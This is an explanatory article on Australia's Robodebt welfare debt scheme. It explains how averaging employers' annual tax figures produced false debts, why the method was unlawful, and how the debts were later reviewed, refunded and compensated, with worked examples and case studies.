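# Australia's Robodebt scheme: automated welfare debts, failed review and the long work of putting them right

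## What was Robodebt?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to try to recover welfare money from people it believed it had overpaid. Officials compared what people had told Centrelink, the government service that pays social security benefits, with what their employers had told the tax office. Where the two differed and the person did not supply fortnightly pay details, the government spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as income. The government raised roughly $1.7 billion in debts (all sums are in Australian dollars) against more than 400,000 people, with little human checking for most of those years. Some of those people owed less than the letters claimed, and some owed nothing. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that this kind of average could not by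 itself show that a debt existed. Cancelling the debts, refunding the money and compensating people has taken longer than the scheme ran, and was still going on in 2026.

### Payments by the fortnight, and how they become debts

Centrelink serves retirees, unemployed people, families, carers, parents, students and people with disability, according to the Department of Human Services' *Portfolio Budget Statements 2015-16*. At the time of that budget, the welfare system as a whole paid 7.3 million people about $100 billion a year through 40 payments and 38 supplements (Australian Government, 2015). Robodebt concerned people on income support, the payments that shrink as a person's earnings rise. Many of them had casual or short-term work, so their pay varied, and in some fortnights they earned nothing.

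Under the Social Security Act 1991, what a person may receive depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Catherine Holmes, who led the later Royal Commission into the scheme, explained why in the overview of her findings, carried in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She wrote that the payments exist to support people when they need it, so someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight should get help in that fortnight, regardless of what they earned three months earlier or later.

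Earnings up to a set amount don't affect the payment, and earnings above it reduce the payment. In an invented example, the payment is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings has no effect, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. Someone who earns $300 in a fortnight should receive $400. If she told Centrelink that she had earned only $200, it would have paid her $450, an overpayment of $50.

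People could make such errors without being dishonest. They had to declare their earnings for the Centrelink fortnight, which often did not match their employer's pay period, and Holmes accepted that irregular earners could find inaccuracies hard to avoid.

Centrelink checks for overpayments in what it calls compliance reviews. According to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) report *Management of Selected Fraud Prevention and Compliance Budget Measures*, a review can cut or cancel a person's current payment. If it finds that the person was overpaid in the past, the department "raises" a debt for the difference, which the person owes to the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government. Someone still on benefits repays through deductions from each payment, while a former recipient has to agree to a repayment plan. If a former recipient does not respond, the government can use debt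 collectors or take the money from their tax refund. A ten per cent recovery fee also applies by law in some circumstances, unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

None of this was unusual before Robodebt. In 2016 Centrelink sent debt notices to about 1.57 million people, and only 126,571 of them, around eight per cent, received theirs through the new automated system. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports these figures from an investigation by Richard Glenn, then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Robodebt debts differed from the others in the evidence behind them.

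That evidence began with a discrepancy between the income a person had reported to Centrelink and the income on their tax record. A discrepancy can point to an overpayment, but it can also occur when the person was paid correctly. For example, someone who worked from July to December and received a benefit from January to June has half a year's wages on the tax record and none on the Centrelink record for that financial year, but owes nothing.

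### The bodies involved

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran both Centrelink and the scheme. The department took the name Services Australia on 29 May 2019 and became an executive agency on 1 February 2020, according to a 2021 Ombudsman's report excerpted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law, and for the budget funds for the payments. It also estimated how much a new round of compliance reviews would save, mostly from assumptions that DHS supplied. A formal agreement required DHS to keep DSS informed of progress. The auditors at the ANAO found that the departments had not followed the agreement, and that DSS had not taken responsibility for tracking what the measures actually saved.

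The other half of the comparison came from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which held employers' reports of what they had paid each worker over a financial year. These reports were known as PAYG data, after the "pay as you go" system of income tax. Employers could give the dates a person had worked, but they only had to give the financial year.

A person who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review, in which the department took a fresh look at the decision. They could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. The AAT had two tiers, with an appeal from the first to the second. The Administrative Review Tribunal succeeded it in 2024.

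The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and recommends changes to them. The Federal Court can rule on whether a government decision was lawful. It also hears class actions, in which one case covers many people with similar claims.

### The 2015 budget measure

Centrelink had matched its records against employers' PAYG data since 2004. The matching produced around 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but DHS had only enough staff to investigate the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. From the 2010–11 financial year, it could store the results. By early 2015, as Glenn recounted, DHS held several years of uninvestigated discrepancies, and it proposed an online process that would let it go through all of them.

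In February 2015, DHS put the idea to Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister. Morrison signed his agreement on 20 February, and officials had a proposal ready for the budget process by 3 March. Cabinet approved it, and the measure appeared in the 2015–16 budget in May as part of a package named Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments. The Australian Government's *Part 2*, the budget papers' list of spending measures, estimates the package's savings at $1.7 billion over five years and gives a start date of 1 July 2015.

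Most of that was to come from one initiative in the package, Employment Income Matching, which became Robodebt. The ANAO gave the initiative's expected savings as $1.5 billion, with $329 million due in the first year. DHS planned 866,857 reviews over four years, all of income from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The expected savings averaged about $1,700 per review, including reviews that would produce no savings.

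Holmes, in the overview carried by the Tasmanian Times, reported lower gross savings for the same 866,857 reviews: $1.2 billion in the February minute to ministers and $1.1 billion in the March proposal. The gap may reflect different ways of counting savings. In government accounts, "fiscal balance" savings, the kind behind the $1.5 billion, included every debt DHS raised, while "underlying cash" savings included only the money it expected to collect. For the package as a whole, the auditors put fiscal balance savings at $1,663 million and underlying cash savings at $1,075 million.

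There are good reasons to doubt that $1.5 billion was ever a realistic estimate. It rested on assumptions about how many reviews would find a debt and how large the average debt would be. The two departments told the auditors that they had based such assumptions on historical data, but with a few exceptions they could produce no evidence for those behind the compliance measures audited. Earlier compliance work had also covered the same three financial years. Holmes thought that reviews of about 20,000 files for each year, chosen because they looked the worst, had probably already found most of the money. If so, DHS was planning to review hundreds of thousands of cases that were much less likely to contain a debt worth recovering.

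The government extended the measure before anyone had properly evaluated it. It added the financial years 2013–14 and 2014–15 in its mid-year budget update of December 2015, and three more years, up to 2017–18, in the update a year later.

### Four phases, four names

The scheme's official umbrella term was the Income Compliance Program. After a pilot in the first half of 2015, it went through four phases, each with its own name. "Robodebt" describes the automated phase best, but people reasonably use it for all four because DHS relied on averaged income throughout.

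**PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention, 1 July 2015 to 1 July 2016.** The online system was not ready, so DHS staff did its planned work by hand, including raising debts from tax office data when people did not reply. Services Australia's staff guidance page, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, calls this phase the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. DHS completed 101,563 reviews in the year, above its target of 84,000, but estimated that it needed the equivalent of about 369 full-time staff, while the budget had allowed for 254. The ANAO attributed $331 million in savings to the 84,000 budgeted reviews, just above the savings target. This is a fiscal balance figure, so it includes debts that people had not paid and, in some cases, did not owe.

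The scheme became automated under the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), which ran from 1 July 2016 to 10 February 2017. The computer system sent the letters, people entered their details online, and the system calculated the debt, usually without staff involvement. DHS had planned a full launch on 1 July but started with a limited release of about 1,000 cases. The full rollout began in September, when DHS started sending about 20,000 notices a week. Glenn reported that DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, close to forty times the old annual number. By December, many accounts of wrong debts had appeared in newspapers and on social media, and most Australians first heard about the scheme in this version.

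The scheme was renamed **Employment Income Confirmation** on 11 February 2017 and ran under that name until 30 September 2018. DHS rewrote its letters and stopped automatically adding the ten per cent fee for people who responded, but it kept averaging income. This phase gets less attention than the OCI but was far larger. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at 681,292 reviews, and notes that most of the people the scheme targeted came into it after early 2017. Most of the reviews therefore took place after the press had reported the problem at length.

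**Check and Update Past Income**, the last version of the scheme, began on 30 September 2018. Sources differ on when it ended. Services Australia says it ran until late 2019, which fits the government's announcement on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. In other chronologies it ends on 29 May 2020, the day the government said it would repay the money. November 2019 is the better date for when people stopped receiving new debts of this kind.

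### Timeline

The table includes the later events that mattered most in undoing the debts. A royal commission is Australia's highest form of public inquiry, with powers to compel witnesses and documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | DHS runs a pilot, then begins the manual phase on 1 July |
| July 2016 | Automation begins with the limited release of the OCI; full rollout follows in September |
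| 19 November 2019 | The government announces that it will stop raising debts solely from averaged income |
| 29 May 2020 | The government announces refunds, and the cancellation of unpaid debts, where it had used averaging in whole or in part |
| 11 June 2021 | The Federal Court approves the first class-action settlement, which the parties had reached in November 2020 |
| 7 July 2023 | Catherine Holmes delivers the Royal Commission's report |
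| June 2026 | A new settlement, providing further compensation, wins court approval |

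## How did income averaging turn a tax record into a debt?

To calculate a Robodebt, DHS spread the employer's figure evenly over the reported period and worked out what Centrelink should have paid a person with that steady income. If Centrelink had paid more, DHS treated the difference as a debt. Officials called this income averaging, or sometimes "smoothing". It gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but very few people on income support had pay like that.

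### From payment summary to debt notice

When an employer's annual payment summary did not match a person's Centrelink record, the department wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or update their income by a certain date. It warned that it would otherwise rely on the tax office's information. Justice Murphy (2021) described this process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement.

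DHS used averaging if the person did not reply, sent too little information to explain the discrepancy, or agreed with the employer's figure. It then assumed that the person's own fortnightly reports had been wrong.

Accounts differ on the period over which DHS spread the money. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation, describes averaging over every fortnight of the financial year. Murphy refers to the period of employment. Holmes, in the overview reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, wrote that DHS often used the employment period the employer had given. The employer's period is probably the better description, since a DHS draft from December 2014 already proposed spreading income "over the time of employment". For many people the two methods would have given the same result, because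 an employer could report a five-month job as covering the whole financial year, and DHS would then spread five months' pay over twelve.

As a formula, the calculation has two lines:

*Averaged income per fortnight = employer's total ÷ number of fortnights in the reported period*

*Debt = the sum, over all fortnights on benefits, of (what Centrelink paid − what it would have paid on the averaged income)*

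Holmes described the comparison fortnight by fortnight, and Murphy described it over the whole period under review. These two readings could give different totals if someone's averaged income was lower than their real income in some fortnights, because those fortnights would look like underpayments. Both readings give the same debt in the examples below.

The software also introduced errors. According to Holmes, it sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it could count the same pay twice when it failed to match employers' names. DHS could have fixed those faults, but averaging was a bigger problem because it would have produced false debts even on a system with no bugs.

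### A false debt, worked through

In this illustration, an unemployment payment is $530 a fortnight. The first $104 of fortnightly earnings, called the free area, does not affect the payment. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 by 60 cents. The example leaves out the Working Credit and the Income Bank, two schemes that let people keep more of their benefits when they take up work.

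A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, when her job ends. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on the payment. Each fortnight she correctly reports that she earned nothing, and Centrelink correctly pays her the full $530. Her employer reports the $26,000 she earned and enters the whole financial year as the period.

DHS divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones in which she earned nothing. The first $104 does not reduce her payment, the next $150 reduces it by $75, and the remaining $746 reduces it by $447.60, for a total reduction of $522.60.

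| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What Centrelink paid | Not on benefits | $530.00 |
| What it would have paid on the averaged earnings | Not on benefits | $7.40 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $6,793.80, although she owes nothing. If DHS added the ten per cent recovery fee, the bill would be $7,473.18.

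The amount on her tax record was correct, but averaging moved half of her wages from the months she worked to the months she didn't.

If her employer had entered the real dates, DHS would have divided $26,000 by 13, arrived at the true $2,000 a fortnight, and found no income in the months when she was on benefits. This debt therefore depends on a date that employers did not have to give exactly. But exact dates would not help a casual worker who stayed on the employer's books all year and got no shifts after December. Her employment period was the whole year, so the formula gives her the same false debt of $6,793.80.

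### When averaging gets it right, and when it asks for too little

Averaging does no harm when pay is steady. Suppose someone on the same payment earns $600 every fortnight, all year, from a part-time job. Her employer reports $15,600 for the year, which averages to $600 a fortnight, exactly what she earned. Earnings of $600 reduce the payment by $282.60, to $247.40. If she reported her earnings correctly, Centrelink already paid her that amount and there is no debt.

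If she reported only $400 a fortnight, Centrelink paid her $367.40, which is $120 too much each fortnight. Averaging would then give a debt of $3,120 for the year, which is exactly what she owes.

Averaging could also understate a real debt. If she earned $600 one fortnight and nothing the next, all year, and reported none of it, Centrelink would have overpaid her by $282.60 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $3,673.80. Averaging would treat her pay as $300 a fortnight, which would reduce her payment by $102.60 a fortnight, or $2,667.60 over 26 fortnights. The debt would be about $1,000 too low, because averaging applies the free area even in fortnights when she earned nothing.

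DSS officials noticed in 2014 that the method could err in both directions, but the errors don't seem to have cancelled out. According to a December 2014 DHS planning memo cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, smoothing increased debts by 13.06 per cent. The memo drew on the 866,857 records that the scheme was to review. About two weeks earlier, DHS staff had tried the method on hypothetical debts. For the 2010–11 financial year, it produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of cases and no debt in the other 6 per cent.

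The 94 per cent is weak evidence by itself, because DHS was working with records that its data matching had already picked out, and some of those people had been overpaid. The 13 per cent increase is stronger evidence. It doesn't show how many individual debts were wrong, but DHS had this figure before the scheme began, and it showed that smoothing would make people owe more.

### How many people had steady pay?

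Whether averaging was a tolerable shortcut depends mostly on how many recipients were like the woman with the regular part-time job. The Royal Commission asked Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, to address this question and whether officials could have identified the problems in 2015 with the information available then. The Commission published his March 2023 *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* as his views, not its own.

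Whiteford used DSS data on people who received any of five payments between the 2010–11 and 2018–19 financial years. The payments were Newstart Allowance (then the main unemployment payment), Youth Allowance, Austudy (a payment for students), and the two Parenting Payments, for single and partnered parents. People on these payments made up around 91 per cent of those whose reviews identified discrepancies and possible overpayments between 2016 and 2019.

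He reported in The Conversation that, among recipients who had income, it was stable over the whole financial year for less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, around 5 per cent of those on Newstart or Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on Parenting Payments.

The swings were also large enough to affect payments. More than 90 per cent of the people with variable income had periods when it was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when the gap was over $200. At the illustrative rates above, a $200 error in a fortnight's income can change that fortnight's payment by up to $120.

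These figures cover everyone on the five payments who had income, not only people who received Robodebts, so they don't show what share of the debts were wrong. They may also slightly overstate the problem. Where an employer gave accurate dates, averaging only required pay to be steady for the length of the job, and someone could have had steady pay for five months without having a stable income over the year. Still, averaging could only work as a general rule if most people had steady earnings, and in every group Whiteford examined, at most one in ten did.

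Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients made up 75 per cent of the people affected by Robodebt, and only 20 to 40 per cent of them had earnings while on those payments. The rest were still exposed to averaging if they had worked at another time in the same financial year, like the woman in the first example.

This must have been a common position, because people often moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, and during the year about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Whiteford put the number who received it at some point in the year at nearly 1.2 million. This is less than the sum of the first two figures, presumably because some people left and came back.

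Students were especially exposed because Australia's financial year runs from July to June, while courses usually start early in the calendar year. Someone who leaves a job to study therefore often does so halfway through a tax year. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to concede that her debt was invalid, told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed Austudy only in the second half. She said it was "really obvious" that the department had averaged her pay over the whole year.

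Income averaging suited casual workers poorly because their hours and pay often varied. Whiteford cited Australian Bureau of Statistics figures for 2014 showing that nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and around 53 per cent had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. These proportions had been broadly stable since 2008, so anyone designing a compliance scheme in 2015 could have consulted them.

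Whiteford counted more than 20 changes to social security law since 1980 that were meant to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, including the Working Credit and the Income Bank. People who responded by picking up occasional shifts were more likely to have the uneven income that averaging got wrong. Whiteford had written about averaging in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that Centrelink couldn't possibly have done it.

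### What the Social Security Act required

The income tests are in Chapter 3 of the Social Security Act 1991. Murphy explained that since July 2010 they had applied to income calculated fortnightly. Under section 1223, a person owes the Commonwealth a debt if they obtained the benefit of a social security payment they were not entitled to.

Together, these provisions require an official who wants to establish a debt from undeclared earnings to show what the person's income was in the fortnights concerned. An annual total is good evidence that the person earned the money at some time in the year, but the same $26,000 could have been earned in many different fortnightly patterns, only some of which involve an overpayment. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told the legal magazine LSJ that Centrelink had to be satisfied that the person was not entitled to the benefit in that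 particular fortnight, and that nobody could be satisfied of that by spreading an annual figure across the year.

DHS had a legal argument for averaging. In October 2014 an officer in its compliance branch circulated a summary, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in which the officer claimed that section 1068-G8 of the Act allowed the department to average income. In the same sentence the officer cited section 8 of the Act and acknowledged that staff generally assessed employment income in the period in which a person earned, derived or received it, but described this as "current policy".

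The government could change fortnightly assessment without going to Parliament if it was only a policy, but not if the Act required it. DSS advised in 2014 that averaging over a long period did not accord with the legislation, and the Royal Commission later reached the same conclusion. Holmes pointed out that a lawful version of the scheme would have needed a retrospective change, going back years, to the rules under which people had already received their payments. She expected that Parliament and the public would have opposed such a change.

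In a defence filed in the class action in July 2020, the Commonwealth eventually admitted that averaged tax office data could not validly establish a debt of a particular amount without other information that could support the conclusion that the person's fortnightly income was consistent.

The Federal Court set out the fault in more detail in June 2021, in declarations made as part of the settlement. It declared that a decision to raise a debt under section 1223 was invalid where all of these conditions applied:

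- The person's rate of payment depended on their fortnightly income.
- The Commonwealth assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It relied solely on tax office data for this assumption, and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount, or any other evidence to support it.
- It had arrived at the fortnightly figure by averaging the data over a longer period.

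The third condition means the court did not declare averaging unlawful in every case. If DHS had held payslips or an employer's letter showing regular pay of $600 a fortnight, the declaration would not have covered its decision.

For the part-time worker who earned $600 every fortnight and reported $400, the averaged debt of $3,120 was exactly right. But if DHS had only her annual total, its decision to raise the debt was still invalid, because it could not know that the figure was right.

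The Commonwealth relied on cases like hers in the class action. It accepted that averaging gave it no legal basis for the debts, but argued that some people really had been overpaid and that it therefore had a "juristic reason" to keep their money. The applicants replied that Australian law did not recognise such a reason. The parties agreed to settle on the first day of the trial, so the court did not have to decide the question.

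### Silence and the burden of proof

DHS's practical defence was that it had given people the chance to supply better information. The same December 2014 draft said that people would see the tax office's figures online and be able to update them before the department applied them.

People knew more about their own work than DHS did, and they already had to report their earnings every fortnight. If someone sent in payslips and DHS calculated the debt from those, the fault in averaging did not arise. Murphy thought legal challenges to these debts would probably fail, even when a Robodebt letter had prompted the person to send the payslips.

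But an annual total was not evidence of fortnightly income, even if DHS had warned people that it would use it that way. If a person did not reply, the department still had only their own fortnightly reports and the employer's total. The reports were usually its only direct evidence of what the person had earned in a given fortnight, and it replaced them with an average. In the first worked example, the two records are consistent, because the woman earned $26,000 over the year but nothing in any fortnight from January to June.

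DHS had reason from the start to doubt that people who failed to reply had no good explanation. In its 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and Holmes noted that many former recipients might have moved or stopped checking their online accounts since leaving benefits. Officials had recognised that silence raised a legal question. In January 2015 one asked the department's lawyers whether staff could apply the information and "automatically assess the outcome" if a person failed to act.

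Replying did not always help either. Some people went online and confirmed the employer's figure because it was what they had earned that year. According to Holmes, DHS did not warn them that it would average that figure to raise a debt. In the earlier example, DHS would treat a person who confirmed earning $26,000 a year as having confirmed earning $1,000 every fortnight.

Townsend argued that the scheme shifted the burden of proof by making recipients show that they owed nothing, when Centrelink should have had to show that they owed a debt. He thought it predictable that many disadvantaged people would be unable to do this. DHS was asking about earnings from as long as five years earlier, but the advice on its own website, at least when the scheme started, was to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former boss to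 know they had been on welfare.

Murphy wrote that the government was clearly responsible for ensuring that a debt had a proper basis in law before claiming that a citizen owed it. He considered this especially important here because many of the people concerned were vulnerable and knew far less than the Commonwealth about how it had calculated the debts.

The ten per cent recovery fee needed even stronger evidence, because DHS could charge it only after concluding that the person had broken the Social Security (Administration) Act by failing to report a change in income. Holmes found that later internal legal advice seemed to assume such a breach whenever averaging produced a debt. In the first worked example, DHS would charge the woman $679.38 for failing to report wages she never earned.

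DHS could also get the missing information from employers. It had the legal power to ask them what they had paid a person and when, and its compliance officers had been using that power for years.

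## What did staff check before, and would keeping them have been enough?

For years before Robodebt, DHS compliance officers asked employers what a person had earned in each fortnight, and averaged annual income only as a last resort. DHS stopped asking employers in July 2015 and brought in the automated system a year later. During that first year, staff still did the work and they also averaged income, so the switch from people to computers does not by itself explain Robodebt.

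### What an officer used to do

Each year, DHS's data matching produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of them. They chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of an overpayment, according to the blog barnoldlaw (2023).

Glenn described the steps in an appendix to his 2017 report. If it looked as though Centrelink had overpaid someone, a compliance officer sent them a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof of income. Someone on benefits who ignored the notice could lose their payments. A former recipient who ignored it risked up to 12 months in prison, unless they had a reasonable excuse or were unable to comply.

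If the person sent nothing useful, the officer generally wrote to the employer for payroll records, which showed the person's earnings in each fortnight. If the employer couldn't supply them, the officer could try other organisations that might have the information. The officer then entered the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator called Multical to check whether the person had been overpaid.

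DHS's guidelines made averaging a last resort, allowing it only if "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and two other members of the Ombudsman's staff, noted that DHS acknowledged in the same guidelines that averaging could make a debt too high or too low if the person's pay varied. Holmes found that officers had averaged "relatively seldom" before Robodebt, in a passage quoted by LSJ. They usually had the person's agreement and other information suggesting the result would be reliable.

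The older process had its own faults. Trying hard to find payslips did not make a debt any better founded if the officer still had only an average to base it on. DHS also used less judgment in charging the ten per cent recovery fee than the law suggested. Glenn noted in 2017 that, until recently, DHS had automatically added the fee to all debts unless the person was in an exempt group or said that personal reasons had affected their reporting.

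Many of the people DHS contacted also turned out to owe nothing. In 2007–08, DHS took no further action on about 17 per cent of discrepancies after contacting the person, and by 2009–10 the share was 25.5 per cent. Since officers concentrated on the riskiest cases, the share would probably be higher among the 280,000 cases a year that they left alone, which were the ones DHS wanted Robodebt to reach.

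### A year of averaging by hand

On 1 July 2015, DHS officers stopped asking employers for pay records to calculate debts and stopped sending legal notices. Instead, they wrote to the person about the discrepancy and asked them to phone the compliance team. If the person did not call within 21 days, or gave incomplete information, the officer averaged the tax office figure and calculated the debt from that.

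Under Robodebt, employers' tax data became the "primary source" of information about earnings, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. DHS could use these data to raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them.

The pilots had given DHS an idea of how often it would rely on that data. About 40 per cent of people made contact, and half of those chose to go ahead on the tax office's figures. So at most about one person in five supplied fortnightly details that could have replaced the average. Nearly 70 per cent of the pilot reviews produced a debt, at an average of $2,546, and few people appealed. A department looking for savings could easily have taken these results for success.

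One safeguard remained in the manual phase. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation, tell them what to do and enter the figures for them. Glenn thought DHS's project team had failed to recognise how much this mattered when it planned the online version.

### One case in the automated system

The OCI sent its first letter to a person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. The person had 21 days to confirm their income online. If they had not done so after 14 days, the system sent a reminder. If they also missed the deadline in the reminder, the system averaged the employer's figure and sent a debt notice.

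Glenn followed the case of a woman he called Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 when she moved for personal reasons, and then claimed Newstart Allowance. On 30 September 2016, Centrelink sent her a letter about discrepancies in the financial years from 2010 to 2012, but she did not respond. Her former employer had told the tax office that she worked there for all of 2010–11, so the system spread her pay over the whole year. Her debt notice was for $5,874.53.

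On 3 November she asked for a reassessment online. She declared that she had stopped working for the business, and uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. The online process should then have stopped so that an officer could call her. An officer looked at the case on 23 November but wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The next day DHS mistakenly sent her a letter telling her that the review was complete and she didn't need to do anything more.

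On 2 December, nine weeks after the first letter, a debt collection agency asked her to pay the full $5,874.53 immediately. She called Centrelink on 8 December, and staff sent her back to the website. Five days later, by her account, an officer told her she could do nothing without payslips and a separation certificate, a document in which an employer confirms that someone has left. She had already tried to get these, but the business had changed hands several times. She asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, and the officer told her this was her responsibility.

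DHS finally reassessed the case by hand on 18 January 2017 and reduced the debt to zero. Centrelink's own records already showed that it had contacted the employer on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she had left on 26 November.

People who went online in time could still get a similar debt. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his annual income because the figure was correct, and received a debt of $3,777.43. Ms D had her payslips and a diary of her hours, but could not work out how to enter her earnings for each fortnight. DHS told Glenn that the system would have used a fortnightly breakdown if she had supplied one.

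The system added the recovery fee if a person never made contact or if, when asked, they indicated that no "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare their income accurately. Many people could not have known that this question was their chance to avoid the fee. DHS mentioned the fee in the first letters in July 2016, but not the exception for a reasonable excuse. It added an explanation of the exception to the initial letter in August, but left it out of the reminders and debt notices.

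The system could also send a debt to collectors automatically. Ms G emailed DHS on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation of her debt, while she was caring for a sick newborn. An officer called her once but did not reach her. On 2 December the system referred her debt to a collection agency because she had not made a payment arrangement. As with other Centrelink debts, DHS could also take the money from a tax refund. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector, because Centrelink had written to an address they had left years earlier.

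In these seven cases from Glenn's report, DHS cut or removed the debt after a reassessment or further information:

| Person | First debt | After reassessment | What DHS relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | A manual reassessment |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | A manual reassessment, after she sent payslips and other evidence |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | Further details of his earnings |
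| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | Payslips and a manual assessment |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | Payslips, checked by a specialist |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | A manual reassessment |
| Mr J | $92.28 | $0 | Earnings he gave verbally |

Together the debts fell from $20,689.41 to $1,717.34, or by about 92 per cent. Glenn chose these cases from complaints to illustrate problems, so the percentage isn't an estimate for Robodebts in general. But the cases show how far an averaged debt could be from the one DHS reached with better evidence. Ms C agreed to pay the collectors $500 at once and $80 a week after that, and the first $500 would have covered nearly everything she turned out to owe.

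### Letters, reviews and debts

The old process involved about 20,000 investigations a year. In late 2016 the OCI was sending about 20,000 letters a week, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because sending a letter is not the same as carrying out an investigation.

DHS sent the letter to ask someone to explain a discrepancy. A review, which DHS called an "intervention", was the process that followed, and it could involve several letters. A debt arose only if DHS calculated an overpayment at the end. It is therefore fairer to compare the 20,000 old investigations with the 783,000 reviews DHS expected to carry out in 2016–17. That figure was a forecast, and DHS paused the OCI in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

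The weekly figure probably counts first letters, one for each review. At that rate, the roughly 40 weeks from the September rollout to the end of the financial year would produce 800,000 letters, which is close to DHS's forecast. DHS sent OCI debt notices to only 126,571 people in all of 2016, whereas 15 weeks of letters at the full rate would have come to about 300,000. Comparing these two figures doesn't show what share of reviews led to a debt, because many people who received letters in November and December still had time to reply.

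Press reports often mixed these counts up. iTnews' *Ombudsman to investigate Centrelink data matching* reported that the system produced as many as 20,000 "debt claims" a day. At that rate, DHS would have finished its planned reviews for the year in 40 days. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) cited a reported 20 per cent error rate, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 "debt collection notices" sent each week. Most of these notices were presumably letters about discrepancies, and the 20 per cent were people who explained the discrepancy and had no debt.

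Glenn objected to calling this an error rate, because DHS was entitled to ask about a discrepancy and the old process had produced a similar figure. He was right, but the figure is not evidence that the debts were accurate, because it covers only people whose cases ended without a debt. Anyone who never replied and received a false debt was in the other 80 per cent.

DHS told Glenn in February 2017 that it had not modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, although its December 2014 planning memo had estimated the overall effect as an increase of 13.06 per cent. Glenn suggested that DHS test a large sample of OCI debts, including those of people who had not responded.

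### Who did the work now?

Meers and colleagues compared the OCI with Centrelink's fortnightly income reporting and the tax office's online tax return, which also relied on people to enter their own information. People using those services were entering recent income, generally knew they needed to keep records, and were still dealing with the agency. Under the OCI, people were asked for details from up to six financial years earlier, and many of them had left Centrelink long ago.

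The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep their records for two years. DHS's website had suggested keeping payslips for six months. After the OCI began, DHS changed its advice to keeping them indefinitely, which didn't help people who had already thrown them away.

DHS could compel an employer to produce records, but a former employee could only ask for them. Some employers had changed payroll systems and no longer had the old records, and others had paid in cash. Glenn also mentioned people whose employer had been a violent former partner. He thought it unreasonable to make people collect evidence from several years ago or evidence they could not obtain. Bank statements were often the best substitute, but they could cost money, and some staff told people that DHS would not accept them, although it always had when nothing better was available.

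People also spent a lot of time dealing with Centrelink. Mr J spent more than an hour and a half on three calls about a debt of $92.28. Ms M had at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months, one of which ended in a debt of $533.33, and she was still waiting for an internal review when Glenn wrote. According to an extract on barnoldlaw (2022), participants in a later Senate inquiry reported that staff could not explain their debts or contradicted what other staff had told them. One person paid the full amount just to end the matter.

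DHS did not save as much labour as it had hoped. It recruited staff and moved others to support the OCI, but Glenn still found too few people on the phones. In 2015, the Ombudsman's office had warned that moving Centrelink services online often led to more contact, because people needed help with access or wanted to know what was happening. Without the compliance team's number, many people called Centrelink's general lines and reached staff who had little training in the OCI. DHS had told these staff to direct people to the website first, and many customers' records included a note with the same instruction.

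From the beginning, DHS planned to offer a staffed review to people in remote areas, people who needed an interpreter, and people with a "vulnerability indicator" on their file, a marker for problems such as homelessness or psychiatric illness. But DHS had designed the markers for jobseekers who might have trouble meeting the conditions of their payments, so someone who fell ill or became homeless after leaving benefits might have no marker. Ms C, who did not have one, told the Minister for Social Services in January 2017 that she had lost her job as a result of dealing with the debt and had been having suicidal thoughts.

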